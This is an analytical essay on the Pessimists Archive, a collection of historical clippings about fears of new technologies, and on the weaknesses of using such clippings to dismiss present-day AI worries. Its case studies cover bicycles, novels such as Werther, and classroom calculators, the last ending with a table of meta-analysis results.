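# The Pessimists Archive and the argument from past technology fears

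## What the Pessimists Archive is and what is argued from it

The Pessimists Archive is a collection of old newspaper clippings about fears of things that most readers now take for granted, such as bicycles, novels, elevators, the telephone and the Walkman. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, curates it and publishes the clippings on social media, on a website and in a newsletter. Jason Feifer, the editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, also made a podcast for it for about seven years. Anslow presents many of the clippings with a hint at a present-day worry, which since 2023 has often been artificial intelligence (AI). People who find the current alarm about AI overdone like to cite the collection, and its newsletter displays endorsements from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

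### From a Twitter feed to a newsletter

Feifer wrote in *I made changes. It was scary. Here’s what I learned!* that the Pessimists Archive Twitter feed already had a following when he created the podcast of the same name. Product Hunt's *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast* lists an episode on the Walkman in September 2016, with Anslow as its maker, and Play Podcasts counts 62 episodes between 2016 and 2023, so the feed existed by 2016 at the latest. Its exact start date is harder to establish, and one listener who reviewed Apple Podcasts' *Pessimists Aloud*, a spin-off in which a narrator reads old articles, remembers the project as a blog.

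Accounts differ on who made the podcast. Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising*, a profile of the show, says Feifer wrote, produced and hosted it. HackerNoon's *Pessimists Archive* (2020) lists Feifer and Anslow as co-hosts, but it only summarizes the Timber profile in a few lines, so the profile deserves more trust. Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’* describes a collaboration between Feifer and the "digital archivist" Anslow, which fits the Product Hunt credit. Accounts of the archive itself are more consistent. Bored Panda's *Fear Of Old Things When They Were New* names Anslow as its creator, and the Pessimists Archive newsletter calls him "Founder and Curator". Feifer calls the podcast his own but makes no such claim to the feed. Most likely, Anslow founded the archive and Feifer built a podcast on it with Anslow's help.

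Feifer later renamed the show *Build for Tomorrow* because fans told him their friends expected a gloomy programme when they heard the old name. He said the show had launched four years before the change, which suggests he renamed it in 2020 or 2021. By then, episodes averaged 50,000 listeners, according to Timber. The last item in the feed, dated 14 March 2023 on Podbean's *Build For Tomorrow* page, announces Feifer's next podcast.

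Anslow kept the original name for the newsletter. It goes back at least to March 2021 and had about 119 posts by April 2026. The pace has dropped, and the Pessimists Archive post list has five posts between January and November 2026. Freethink, an online magazine, reprints some of the articles.

### Purpose and money

On its website, the Pessimists Archive calls looking back at old fears the "best antidote to fear of the new". It hopes for a debate about new technology that "avoids the pitfalls of moral panic and incumbent protectionism". Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for exaggerated public alarm about a group or practice that supposedly threatens a society's values. Incumbent protectionism occurs when an established firm or profession encourages such alarm, or uses the law, to keep a competitor out.

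Those two phrases reflect a theory about where fear of technology comes from, which Anslow holds openly. He told Bored Panda that he started the archive out of frustration with cynicism about new technologies, and that the clippings show how powerful people use irrational fears to preserve their standing. In a conversation with the writer Robert Tracinski, he talked about "Luddite populism", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Tracinski, in *Luddite Populism*, places it on both the left and the right. Anslow has also argued about AI under his own name, which makes him a party to the dispute in which others cite his archive. His columns on The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow* page include "The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI" (September 2023) and "The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington" (March 2024). "Doomer" is the critics' word for someone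 who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

The Pessimists Archive has several sources of funding. Its website credits organisations that support the project "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and it invites advertisers and partners. Readers can subscribe for $20 a month or become patrons for $100 a month or $1,000 a year, and donors can make tax-deductible gifts through other nonprofits. At least one article had its own sponsor. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, paid for *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, which Anslow published in June 2026. The article is about a 1995 program that scanned networks for security holes, and the outcry when its makers gave it away to anyone. FIRE counts code as speech and lists AI policy among its concerns, so the subject fitted its interests. Readers can check the clippings against the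 original newspapers, but the funding is a reason to ask which clippings Anslow and his backers would have been less keen to publish.

### How an entry comes about

An entry in the archive is either a single clipping or a newsletter article built on several. Anslow told Bored Panda that the project would be impossible without online archives, where he can "search newspaper scans as easily as web pages" and do alone what used to take a team. He posts a headline or a few lines of alarm from the scans with a date and, usually, the name of the paper, often without comment. In one clipping, from the Montreal *Gazette* of 1926, movies, radios, automobiles and popular fiction are blamed for pupils' inability to concentrate, and readers are left to make the comparison with smartphones themselves.

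Anslow makes the comparison explicit elsewhere. He introduced a March 2026 article on New York's old ban on free legal advice over the radio by mentioning the city's move against legal advice from AI. He asked "Remind you of anything?" in the subtitle of an October 2026 article about a computer that upset mathematicians' idea of a proof in 1976.

The entries are more varied than the project's name suggests. Many concern health. In 1906 a full page in the St. Louis *Post-Dispatch* warned of chauffeur's wrist, typewriter back and telephone ear, and in 1889 a doctor endorsed the idea that electric light was bad for the eyes. Some entries show established businesses attacking a new competitor, as when they called artificial ice unnatural. Others cover subjects other than machines, including jazz, skateboarding, slang and Ozzy Osbourne. A few express no fear. On 9 October 1903, weeks before the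 Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* guessed that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years to develop. The writer was wrong and thought the effort a waste of money, but did not warn of any harm, so the article should not be counted among foolish fears.

The entries on the 1918 influenza pandemic do not fit well with the rest. Pessimists Archive's *7 Stupid Reactions to Flu Mask Laws in 1918 Pandemic* makes fun of people who resisted compulsory face masks, including a man who said he would rather spend the rest of his life in jail than wear one and held out for two days. When San Francisco's order expired at noon on 21 November 1918, crowds tore off their masks and stamped on them (Prabhu, *Masking Trouble*, 2021). Cases rose not long afterwards and the city brought the rule back, according to Pessimists Archive's *Masked Smile (Article Reading)*. The pandemic killed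 some 50 million people (World Economic Forum, *Face masks*, 2020).

These items mock people who would not listen to a warning. Health officers raised the alarm in 1918, and the disease they feared was deadly, though how much the masks helped is a separate question. A collection meant as an antidote to alarm therefore includes at least one case in which the scoffers look foolish. The items could still be classed as fear of the new if the mask is treated as the novelty, and the archive does hold a 1919 clipping in which doctors blame cases of insanity on the sight of masked crowds.

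Another difficulty is that a reported panic may never have happened. In 1938 Orson Welles staged H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* on radio as a series of news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and the next day's front pages reported mass hysteria among listeners. Pessimists Archive's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic was Anti-Radio Propaganda* follows two media scholars, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, in arguing that the hysteria probably never happened. A ratings survey of 5,000 households found about 2 per cent listening. Researchers checked claims that hospitals had treated people for shock and found them false. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimated that fewer than 50 of about 130 million Americans were frightened enough to run outside. They argue that newspapers were losing advertising to radio and used the broadcast to make it look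 irresponsible.

Anslow's debunking of the 1938 radio panic is among the better pieces in the archive, but it also gives reason to doubt the archive's usual method. If newspapers could invent a national panic, then a clipping that reports widespread fear is good evidence of what an editor chose to print and much weaker evidence of what the public felt. Anslow applies that caution to radio, but it applies equally to a column about bicycles or novels.

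### Some terms

A technology panic is widespread alarm about a new technology, out of proportion to the evidence of harm. If Pooley and Socolow are right, the newspapers' campaign against radio in 1938 was an example.

A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not come, and would not have come even if everybody had ignored the warning. Newspapers once blamed radio for droughts, but stations kept broadcasting with no effect on the weather. The second condition matters when people act on a warning. If an inspector warns that a bridge will collapse, and it stands because engineers strengthen it, the warning was not a false alarm, although a newspaper reader a century later might think it was.

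A reference class is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new one. A doctor assessing a new sedative for pregnant women could compare it with all medicines, or with earlier sedatives given in pregnancy, including thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. The doctor will be much more worried in the second case, even though the drug is the same.

A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. If newspapers had raised 100 alarms about household gadgets and 90 had come to nothing, the base rate would be 90 per cent. That would be a sensible starting guess at the chance that an alarm about the next gadget would also come to nothing, before anyone had looked at the gadget itself.

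### Two versions of the argument

People use the archive to make the curated-history argument. They point to a chosen set of past fears that now look foolish and conclude that a present fear is foolish too. The argument has a weak form and a strong form, and speakers switch between them without saying so.

The weak form runs as follows:

1. Many past warnings about new technologies predicted harms that never came.
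2. Those warnings seemed reasonable at the time to educated people, who could not tell from the inside that they were overreacting.
3. Some present warnings about AI resemble them in theme and tone.
4. So people should be slower to believe an alarm about AI, and should ask for evidence beyond the fact that it sounds convincing.

The strong form is shorter:

1. Past fears of new technologies turned out to be unfounded.
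2. The fear of AI is another fear of a new technology.
3. So the fear of AI is unfounded.

Timber's description of the podcast is close to the weak form: the umbrella and the elevator no longer frighten anyone, so "perhaps calm down" about today's inventions. A person could follow that advice and still conclude, after looking into it, that some AI risk is serious. The strong form requires the first premise to be true of all or nearly all past fears, and a collection of fears chosen because they came to look foolish cannot establish that. The second premise assumes that "new technologies" is the right reference class. Someone who classed AI with asbestos would reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning.

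The Bored Panda interview moves from one form to the other. Anslow remarked that in the 1950s Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and computing pioneer, had already warned of mass unemployment and human extinction. The interviewer then concluded that people will probably go on mocking those who are scared of AI. But the age of a warning does not show that it is false, especially when the thing it warned about did not yet exist. Anslow does not always go as far as his admirers. In *New Podcast*, McBride groups the panic over AI with those over the Walkman, coffee and chess, but the episode he is advertising is about the one AI fear that Anslow thinks deserves serious consideration.

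Feifer also has an argument that doesn't rely on the archive's clippings. He told Boulder Weekly that modern human behaviour is about 50,000 years old, and that it is "statistically unlikely" that the small stretch in which we live is the one in which everything changes. A life of 80 years is only 0.16 per cent of that span. But the argument assumes that great change is equally likely in every period, and the archive is evidence against that, since nearly all its machines date from the last two hundred years or so. A technology can also do great harm without changing everything.

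### Four questions to ask of every case

Whether an old fear belongs in the argument depends on details that a clipping on its own rarely supplies. Four questions bring them out:

1. What was predicted?
2. By whom, and how widely?
3. What happened?
4. What was done in response?

Saying "it looks silly now" answers none of them, because that describes how a modern reader feels about an object, and the feeling comes largely from having grown up with it. The newsletter has made this point itself, citing a study that found people more cynical about technologies invented after they were born, and the novelist Douglas Adams's rule that whatever exists when you are born seems normal. Anslow uses the rule to explain why older people resist new things, but it explains equally well why people who grow up with a harmful thing find the harm normal.

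Listeners noticed the gap early on. In a MetaFilter thread, *The best antidote to fear of the new is looking back at* (2017), one of them discussed the podcast's episode on recorded music, which covered musicians who feared for their living. The commenter pointed out that the composer John Philip Sousa earned a royalty on every copy of his sheet music, but a company could record and sell the same piece without paying him. Sousa predicted a loss of income, which was a fair description of the law as it stood, and the response included a change in copyright law. A story about a bandleader who disliked the phonograph leaves out both facts.

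In 1911 a newspaper counted 27 aeroplane deaths since the start of the year and asked whether the "sickening human sacrifice to science" was worth while. The phrase is overwrought, but the deaths had happened. Anyone who wants to call the article a false alarm has to find out why flying became safer and whether complaints like this one contributed.

Cars drew the most objections in the thread. One commenter put worldwide road deaths at 1.25 million in 2010. Another was struck by the podcast's passage from the writer Ilya Ehrenburg, who complained in the 1920s that people already called car crashes "accidents" and were growing indifferent to how regularly people died in them. The podcast read such critics in comic accents. Most people today find cars ordinary, roughly as Ehrenburg predicted.

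## Bicycles and novels

Doctors, clergymen and columnists worried about the bicycle a generation before Ehrenburg worried about the car, and by then reviewers and churches had worried about the novel for more than a century. Hardly anyone now thinks either is dangerous, so they make convenient examples of foolish fear. Anslow includes both in his New Year list of habits that people might have resolved to give up a hundred years ago. He writes that some physicians linked cycling to insanity and to deformities of the spine and face, and that people blamed novels for violent crimes by young men.

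Critics warned that bicycles and novels would damage the rider's body or the reader's mind, and that young people, especially young women, would start to live differently. The predictions about bodies were mostly wrong, but many of the predictions about how women would live came true.

### Cycling and the body

One danger of the early bicycle was real. Riders of the penny-farthing sat over a huge front wheel with poor brakes and pitched over the handlebars so often that the fall had a name, "taking a header". *Bicycle face*, a short history in the *New Zealand Medical Journal* (Bartholomew, MacKrill and Bartholomew, 2026), describes this as a genuine risk of serious injury. Anyone who warned about headers was right about the danger, which manufacturers reduced in the late 1880s with the lower "safety bicycle".

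Women took up cycling in large numbers, and many of the medical warnings of the 1890s were aimed at them. The British physician Arthur Shadwell listed nervous exhaustion, internal inflammation, appendicitis and chronic dysentery among the results of cycling, according to Biking France Blog's *Do You Have A Bad Case of the Bicycle Face?* (2022). Arabella Kenealy, another British physician, warned in 1899 that vigorous riding would give women masculine features and endanger their ability to bear children. Bartholomew and colleagues also found warnings of "bicycle heart", foetal deformities, and "bicycle throat", a hoarseness from riding fast in cold weather. *Danger from the Bicycle* (1886) warned men that the narrow saddle would inflame the prostate and lead by stages to kidney disease and death.

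The 1893 prediction that cycling would produce a hunched-back race had a small basis in fact. Doctors called the cyclist's stoop *kyphosis bicyclistarum*, according to ENT & Audiology News' *Beware of Bicycle Face*. In *The Bicycle from a Surgical Standpoint* (1895), a surgeon who had known bicycles for nearly 25 years wrote that it would take many volumes to print all the "exaggerated and nonsensical statements" about leaning forward. He pointed out that racing cyclists stood perfectly straight once they got off. Strangers also cited an acquaintance of his as an awful example of what cycling could do, although the man had been hump-backed since infancy. But the surgeon allowed that extreme leaning might gradually displace the vertebrae.

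Modern measurements suggest he was about right. In *Effects of Cycling on Spine* (2023), researchers scanned 25 recreational cyclists and 23 athletes who did not cycle, and found that the cyclists' spines were more inclined and their lower backs flatter. A single comparison of that size cannot show that cycling caused the difference. *Sagittal spinal morphotype assessment in 8 to 15 years old Inline Hockey players* cites a study in which 58 per cent of elite cyclists had an unusually rounded upper back, but also one that found the same in 63 per cent of young kayakers. Hard training in a bent position seems to affect how people stand, but children do not inherit a stoop their parents acquired from cycling, so it would not produce a hunched-back race.

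Enthusiasts made bad predictions too. *Bicycling for Women* (1895), an article in the *Medical Reporter*, approvingly quoted Dr Dickinson of Brooklyn, who expected cycling to bring "steadier nerves, stronger muscles, painless periods, easy labors". *The New Woman and the “Bicycle Craze”* (1895) warned that the rider's posture and the pressure of the saddle would make difficult labour more common. Cycling neither abolished painful periods nor made childbirth harder for later generations. A collection of old fears would include the second prediction but not the first, although both were guesses based on similarly little evidence.

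Doctors responded mainly with advice. They told women to ride in moderation, sit upright, give up the corset and wear wool next to the skin. The *L. A. W. Bulletin*, a cyclists' paper, imagined a bicycle whose saddle, cranks and gears dealers could fit to each buyer. Some of this may have prevented sore backs and bruises, but it cannot explain why the graver harms did not occur. A great many women rode as far and as fast as they liked, and some of them would have been harmed if the dangers had been real. The warnings about infertility and ruined faces were therefore false alarms in the strict sense.

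### Where "bicycle face" came from

"Bicycle face" was supposedly a strained, fixed expression that came from the effort of balancing and might become permanent. Most accounts credit Shadwell with the phrase, which traces back to his own claim. In "The hidden dangers of cycling" (*National Review*, February 1897), he wrote that he had drawn attention to the look "some time ago" and named it, and that nearly all riders had it "except the small boys". Racing Nellie Bly's *Doctors Triggered Victorian Bicycle Face Hysteria* quotes the passage, and Bartholomew and colleagues cite the same article when they call him the inventor of the term.

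The phrase had been in print for at least a year and a half by then. A columnist used it in the *St. Paul Dispatch*'s "The Bicycle Face" on 12 July 1895, which opened by remarking that "much has been said and written of late" on the subject. In September 1895 the *Literary Digest* attributed the discovery of "the alleged 'bicycle face'" to English medical papers. That fits Shadwell's claim to have coined the phrase but doesn't confirm it, so the credit rests on his own word. If he did coin it, he did so in an earlier piece than the one historians cite.

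The St. Paul column is also a joke, this time about two men in the city assembly who supposedly had bicycle face. One had lost a pedal on an outing and ridden into a tree. The other had worried about the city's garbage for so long that he had something like the face before he ever rode. A few weeks later the *Ottawa Daily Citizen* listed the symptoms, which included a "wildly expectant expression of the eyes". In 1895 the *New York World* included "Don't cultivate a 'bicycle face'" in a list of advice to cyclists, alongside "Don't scream if you meet a cow". Some readers must have taken the condition seriously, but much of the surviving coverage is comedy, and a headline clipped from its page may not show whether the article was serious.

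### How common the alarm was

Medical writers disagreed about cycling throughout the 1890s, but most of the opinions on record were favourable. In June 1895 a Boston doctor, Charles Townsend, reported on the experience of eighteen women physicians in the Boston area. All but one considered cycling of value to the average woman. Most had seen no harm from it, and the others had seen harm only from excess. In *Bicycling for Women* (1895), the *Atlanta Medical and Surgical Journal* used his findings to answer a local minister, Dr Hawthorne, who had called women cyclists indecent and claimed that "many eminent specialists" thought cycling bad for them. The journal replied that his opinion on medicine was worth about as much as "that of a sandfiddler on finance".

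Shadwell met similar resistance. In 1897, the editor of the New York *Medical Record* treated him as a respected man who had gone wrong, and wanted statistics showing harm to women before taking Shadwell's claims seriously. Sarah Hackett Stevenson, the first woman to join the American Medical Association, compared a cyclist's anxious look to that of a straining swimmer, and said it went away once a woman could ride well.

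A minority did believe in "bicycle face". *Some of the Dangers of Bicycling* (1897) applied the term, with no sign of irony, to riders whose nerves had suffered from the constant effort to stay upright. Supporters of cycling could be careless too. *Board of Health Statistics Show Favor to Lady Bicyclers* (1897) reported that fewer women in Massachusetts were dying of tuberculosis as more of them cycled, and said it was "quite likely" that outdoor exercise had helped. Two trends that move together are poor evidence that one caused the other, a weakness its writer would presumably have noticed if deaths had been rising.

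Bartholomew and colleagues searched the National Library of New Zealand's digitized newspapers and found 13 articles on bicycle face in 1895, 27 in 1896 and 30 in 1897, after which the number fell. The peak is one article every twelve days across all the papers in the database, and some of the items were comic verse. The historians' main finding is that a few doctors with access to popular magazines spread the idea while most of the profession doubted it. The counts fit that finding better than they fit the description of the country's newspapers as "awash with warnings" in *Victorian women's 'bicycle face' scare* (MacKrill and Bartholomew, 2026), a popular version of the same research.

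No one surveyed public opinion, but women kept buying bicycles, and the *Medical Reporter* writer remarked that they would go on doing so "without much regard" to the effects because cycling was in fashion. A technology panic, by definition, requires widespread alarm, which is hard to find here. "Bicycle face" looks more like a newspaper fad that a few people sincerely believed in.

### Chaperones, bloomers and crime

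The social warnings often came from people who had no medical objection to cycling. *Woman and the Bicycle* (1895), by the editors of a Buffalo medical journal, recommended the bicycle to women with jobs as the healthiest way to get to work. But it said that a young girl should under no circumstances ride in the evening with the opposite sex "unaccompanied by a proper chaperone", since breaking that rule "would easily lead to ruinous consequences". Eliza Lynn Linton, a British writer who opposed the women's movement, thought the chief danger of cycling was the "intoxication which comes with unfettered liberty".

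Dress was the other main worry. A woman could hardly ride in a long, full skirt, so some riders wore bloomers, loose trousers gathered at the leg. Hawthorne called the woman cyclist "mannish". *Rethinking sports history to include sportswomen in 1900s France* describes a French postcard from around 1900 that showed a woman in trousers riding off and leaving her husband with a crying newborn. But the writer in *The New Woman and the “Bicycle Craze”* who feared harder labours welcomed the clothes, and thought the bicycle likely to be "a blessing to womankind" because of them. Reformers in London had been campaigning against tight corsets and heavy skirts since 1881, before the safety bicycle, so cycling sped up a change that was already under way.

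Some social fears were weaker. The complaint about reduced church attendance on Anslow's list concerns roller skating, not bicycles. Cesare Lombroso, the Italian criminologist, claimed in 1904 that no modern machine had become as important as the bicycle "either as a cause or an instrument of crime". But he blamed the bicycle for a temptation that comes with anything people want and can't afford. A reviewer quoted in *The Bicycle and Crime* (1904) answered that a man who hires a bicycle and doesn't return it would just as readily steal a horse or a watch.

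The bicycle did give women more independence. Commonplace's *How Bicycles Liberated Women in Victorian America* follows May Bragdon and her friends, single professional women in their twenties and thirties who went "bicycle-crazy" in the mid-1890s. They travelled further and met friends without planning ahead, in groups that often included men. They were white and middle-class, and the bicycle changed less for women who could not afford one or had no free afternoons. The American suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony said in 1896 that it had done more to emancipate women "than any one thing in the world". She overstated its role, since paid work and education mattered too, and women in New Zealand had won the vote in 1893, two years before the country's newspapers first mentioned bicycle face. Still, Linton and Anthony agreed that the bicycle was making women more independent.

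Bartholomew and colleagues argue that the medical scare was mostly about this independence, and that men used it to enforce traditional roles. That explains a good deal, since many of the supposed symptoms amounted to looking less feminine. But it doesn't explain everything, because Kenealy and Linton were women, and doctors also warned men about their prostates and spines. Kenealy was also a eugenicist, and she seems to have believed her mistaken theory of heredity, which held that a woman who grew muscular from cycling would pass less femininity on to her daughters and so harm the race.

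### Jefferson's letter

In 1818 Thomas Jefferson answered a correspondent who had asked how best to educate young women. He wrote that a great obstacle was the "inordinate passion prevalent for novels". Once "this poison" infected a mind, he said, the reader rejected plain fact and ended up with "a bloated imagination, sickly judgment, and disgust towards all the real businesses of life". People now write about phones in similar language, which is no doubt why the letter circulates.

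The newsletter article that reproduces it is headlined *Thomas Jefferson Hated Kids Reading*, which misdescribes the letter. Jefferson objected to most novels because they took up time he wanted girls to spend on other books. He made an exception for a few that were true to life and taught "a sound morality", and he recommended Shakespeare, Molière, Pope and others for "pleasure and improvement". Pessimists Archive includes these exceptions in the article, so a careful reader can correct the headline. In 1800 Jefferson told the novelist Charles Brockden Brown that he had spent some of the most agreeable moments of his life "in reading works of imagination", and in 1815 he wrote to John Adams, "I cannot live without books".

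The letter's prediction is hard to test because Jefferson did not say how to recognise a sickly judgment, and no one compared girls who read novels with girls who didn't. It was also one man's private reply, so it cannot show how many people shared his view, though Anslow is right that others had complained about young novel readers for decades. Parents and schools did not act on the letter in any way that can be traced. Novels later became part of the education from which Jefferson wanted to keep most of them, and the generations brought up on them still ran farms, businesses and governments. If he meant that novel readers in general would turn away from the business of life, he was mistaken. He may have meant only that time spent on light fiction is time lost to history or mathematics, which is correct, and modern readers who don't mind that loss have different priorities from his.

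### Werther and imitation

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) is told in letters by a young man who loves a woman he cannot have and finally kills himself. The novel captivated readers across Europe, and some young men dressed in Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. One early German reviewer feared for those "who are not able to distinguish between fiction and reality". Leipzig banned the costume in 1775, and authorities in Italy, Denmark and parts of Germany banned the book. The bookseller Friedrich Nicolai wrote a parody instead. *The Joys of Young Werther (1775)*, in The Public Domain Review, describes it as a conversation between Hans, a youth overwhelmed by the novel, and Martin, an older man tired of the fashion for it.

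The belief that the book led readers to kill themselves has lasted. The Ethics of Suicide, an online collection at the University of Utah, still mentions "a rash of suicides" blamed on it. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* challenges the story with a 2023 study that re-examined the cases. Earlier writers had attributed 19 suicides to the novel in the decades up to 1833. In ten of them, the evidence was that the dead person had owned a copy. Only two could be tied directly to the book, and the further cases the researchers found were no better supported.

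Owning a copy of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* is weak evidence that the novel led to a suicide, because so many young people owned one. If, for illustration, a third of educated young Germans had a copy, then about a third of those who killed themselves for unrelated reasons would have left one behind. People linked the best-known death, that of Christel von Lassberg in Weimar in 1778, to the novel because she had a copy in her pocket.

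Goethe's own testimony is the strongest reason not to dismiss the story. He took some responsibility for von Lassberg's death and published a slightly milder version of the novel in 1787. Decades later he recalled that friends of his had believed they must "transform poetry into reality", and that what began among a few had spread to the general public. He had no obvious reason to invent this, though he couldn't know what these people would have done without the book.

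The alarm therefore combined a strong claim with a weaker one. The strong claim was that an epidemic of suicides had followed the novel, but 19 doubtful cases over half a century, among readers across Europe, do not support it. The weaker claim was that a few vulnerable readers might imitate Werther, which the cases neither establish nor rule out. The bans might also have prevented some deaths, which a list of famous cases cannot show. To find out, a historian would have to compare suicides in towns that banned the book with those in towns that allowed it.

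In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after news reports of a prominent one. He compared the number of suicides after front-page stories with the number expected from the same months in neighbouring years. This comparison cannot show that any particular person had read the story, but later studies have tended to support him, most clearly when the reported suicide was a celebrity's.

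Pessimists Archive rightly points out that Phillips was writing about reports of real deaths, not fiction. It then suggests that excited press reports blaming the novel may themselves have caused some imitation, and ends by asking whether the Werther effect is just another simplistic answer that scapegoats the media. The last two points are hard to reconcile, because the newspapers could have made things worse only if the effect is real. In that case, the reviewers of the 1770s were right that people can get the idea of suicide from something they read, and their mistake was to overlook the newspapers.

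### When the forecast holds and the values change

A warning usually combines a forecast that something will happen with a judgment that it will be bad, and either can be wrong without the other. Shadwell forecast that cycling would cause strained faces and chronic illness. People then and now agree that chronic illness is bad, but his forecast was wrong. Linton correctly forecast that cycling would give women a taste for liberty, but most people later decided she was wrong to call that a danger.

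The two warnings differ in whether later facts could refute them. If Shadwell had seen a century of cyclists with ordinary faces and healthy bowels, he would have had to admit a mistake. If Linton had seen women travelling alone, wearing trousers and going out in the evening with whom they pleased, she would have said that this was exactly what she meant. Only an argument about how women should be able to live could answer her.

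Some warnings are harder to divide this way. When the Buffalo editors wrote of "ruinous consequences" for a girl who rode out with a man after dark, they may well have been describing their own town accurately. In 1895 a girl could lose her reputation that way, and with it her prospects of marriage. But the harm came from how neighbours and employers treated her, so the forecast held only as long as people shared the editors' values.

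The first premise of the curated-history argument is that the harms never came. Shadwell's prediction of dysentery supports that premise, but Linton's of "unfettered liberty" doesn't. Someone who ridicules both in one list shows that Shadwell was mistaken about bodies and that Linton held views most readers now reject. This doesn't show whether people who predict large social changes from a new technology tend to be right about the changes. Linton was right about the change she predicted, and *The Doomers Were Right* makes a general case from examples like hers.

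Linton deserves no special credit for foreseeing that the bicycle would make women more independent, because its supporters said so just as clearly. A machine that carries a person ten miles and back in an afternoon will obviously let a woman get away from her chaperone. Dickinson expected "freer dress" from it, and in 1896 a writer in *Munsey's Magazine* called it a steed on which women "rode into a new world". Linton differed in judging that liberty would be bad for women, and that judgement has not lasted. Opponents also went further and forecast moral collapse and the abandonment of motherhood, but women who cycled went on having families.

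Linton deserves no credit for foreseeing the freedom she feared women would gain, but her fear shouldn't count as a failed forecast either. It is fairest to leave her out of the tally of predictions and dispute her values.

One objection to that argument is that people may simply get used to things. Ehrenburg thought they had got used to road deaths, and a reader who grew up with cars can't easily say he was wrong. The case for welcoming the change is stronger with the bicycle. Anthony praised it in 1896, when it was still a novelty, and she had campaigned for women's rights for decades before it arrived, so habit cannot explain her opinion. The women the bicycle gave freedom to were also the ones it was supposed to harm. Unlike the people killed by cars, May Bragdon and her friends could judge the change from their own afternoons out.

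## Calculators in the classroom

Teachers who objected to pocket calculators in the 1970s and 1980s mostly made predictions about arithmetic skills, which are much easier to test than a novel reader's judgement. Over three decades, researchers ran more than a hundred studies, typically comparing classes that learned with calculators to classes that learned without them. Most results favoured calculators or showed no difference, but they were less favourable for younger children, whom the protesters worried about most.

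### What teachers feared

The simplest worry was that pupils would lose the ability to do sums. *Computational Skill Is Passe*, published in The Mathematics Teacher in 1977, reported a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents agreed that many workers and consumers still needed speed and accuracy in arithmetic. One reason they gave was that people don't always carry a pocket calculator. Mobile phones eventually gave most people a calculator to carry, but by then the pupils of the 1970s had been adults for years.

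Others worried that students would lack understanding or become dependent on calculators. Frank Hawthorne of the New York State Education Department, quoted in an early article by Pendleton, called the calculator a valuable tool, "but only to an operator who understands the basic ideas". Diane Harvey, a high school mathematics teacher in Ohio, said that when the electronic cash registers failed at the restaurant where her son worked, the young staff couldn't add up the bills and the restaurant almost had to close.

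Anslow's archive covers this dispute through a 1984 newspaper article about the slide rule, a ruler with a sliding strip that engineers and pupils used to multiply and divide. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so 2 times 3 and 20 times 30 look the same on it, and the user has to estimate the size of the answer. Bruce Campbell, a mathematician and computer scientist, said in the article that people who punch numbers into a machine "can lose the sense of" that size.

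Pessimists Archive's *When Educators Mourned the Slide Rule* dismisses these concerns as outdated, because computers are faster and people now have many other ways to learn. It rejects the idea that the slide rule is "necessary for teaching mathematical concepts", but John Strack, the teacher it quotes, had not claimed that. In a longer extract in Boing Boing's *moral panic article from 1984 about the demise of slide rules* (2023), he calls the slide rule a good tool for teaching concepts, but not the only one. He asked how pupils who only punch in numbers would learn the concepts. Other teaching materials resolve his concern only if schools use them.

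### The protest in Washington

In April 1986 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), an influential American association, met in Washington and called for calculators in school mathematics "at all levels". It wanted teachers to spend the time saved on understanding and problem-solving. Outside the hotel, protesters held signs such as "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Rothman (1986), in *Math*, describes the protesters as a small group of teachers led by John Saxon, an Oklahoma textbook publisher.

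Saxon was a retired Air Force test pilot turned mathematics teacher, and his books relied on regular drill. He had a commercial reason to oppose the NCTM's policy, which threatened the books' appeal. He also had a better reason, because some teachers credited his high school books with dramatic improvements in test scores.

Another of the signs read "Anything But Calculators", but The Christian Science Monitor's *The great calculator debate* reported that most people on that side were "not total abolitionists" and wanted more caution in the early grades. Jed Babbin, who sat on an advisory committee for schools in Arlington, Virginia, would have preferred no calculators until grade six, when pupils are about eleven. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, Saxon accepted them in high school and perhaps in junior high. The critics wanted something close to a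 ban for young children but accepted calculators for teenagers.

Few teachers picketed, but many were reluctant to use calculators. In 1986, fewer than half of mathematics teachers used them in lessons, often only to check answers. In Kansas few did so regularly, and in the Lawrence school district none did, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago*. A panellist quoted by Education Week (1982) said people resisted calculators because they were attached to the arithmetic they had learned. That may have been true of many teachers, though a method can work well even if people are attached to it.

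### What the studies found

Two meta-analyses cover most of the research. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled the results of 79 studies from 1969 to 1983, and Ellington (2003) pooled another 54. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed both for an English education charity in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*. They gave more weight to Ellington's because it was more recent and calculators had changed in the meantime.

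The results are effect sizes, which express the gap between the calculator and comparison groups in standard deviations. An effect of 0.14 would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 55th, and an effect of 0.64 would lift the same pupil to about the 74th.

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | 0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
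| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 (29 studies) | 0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem-solving | 0.20 (33 studies) | 0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitudes to mathematics | 0.19 (56 studies) | 0.20 (12 studies) |

The first row matters most for the teachers' warning. If pupils had come to depend on calculators, they should have done worse when the machines were taken away, and on average they didn't. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pupil with a calculator can get a sum right without having learned anything.

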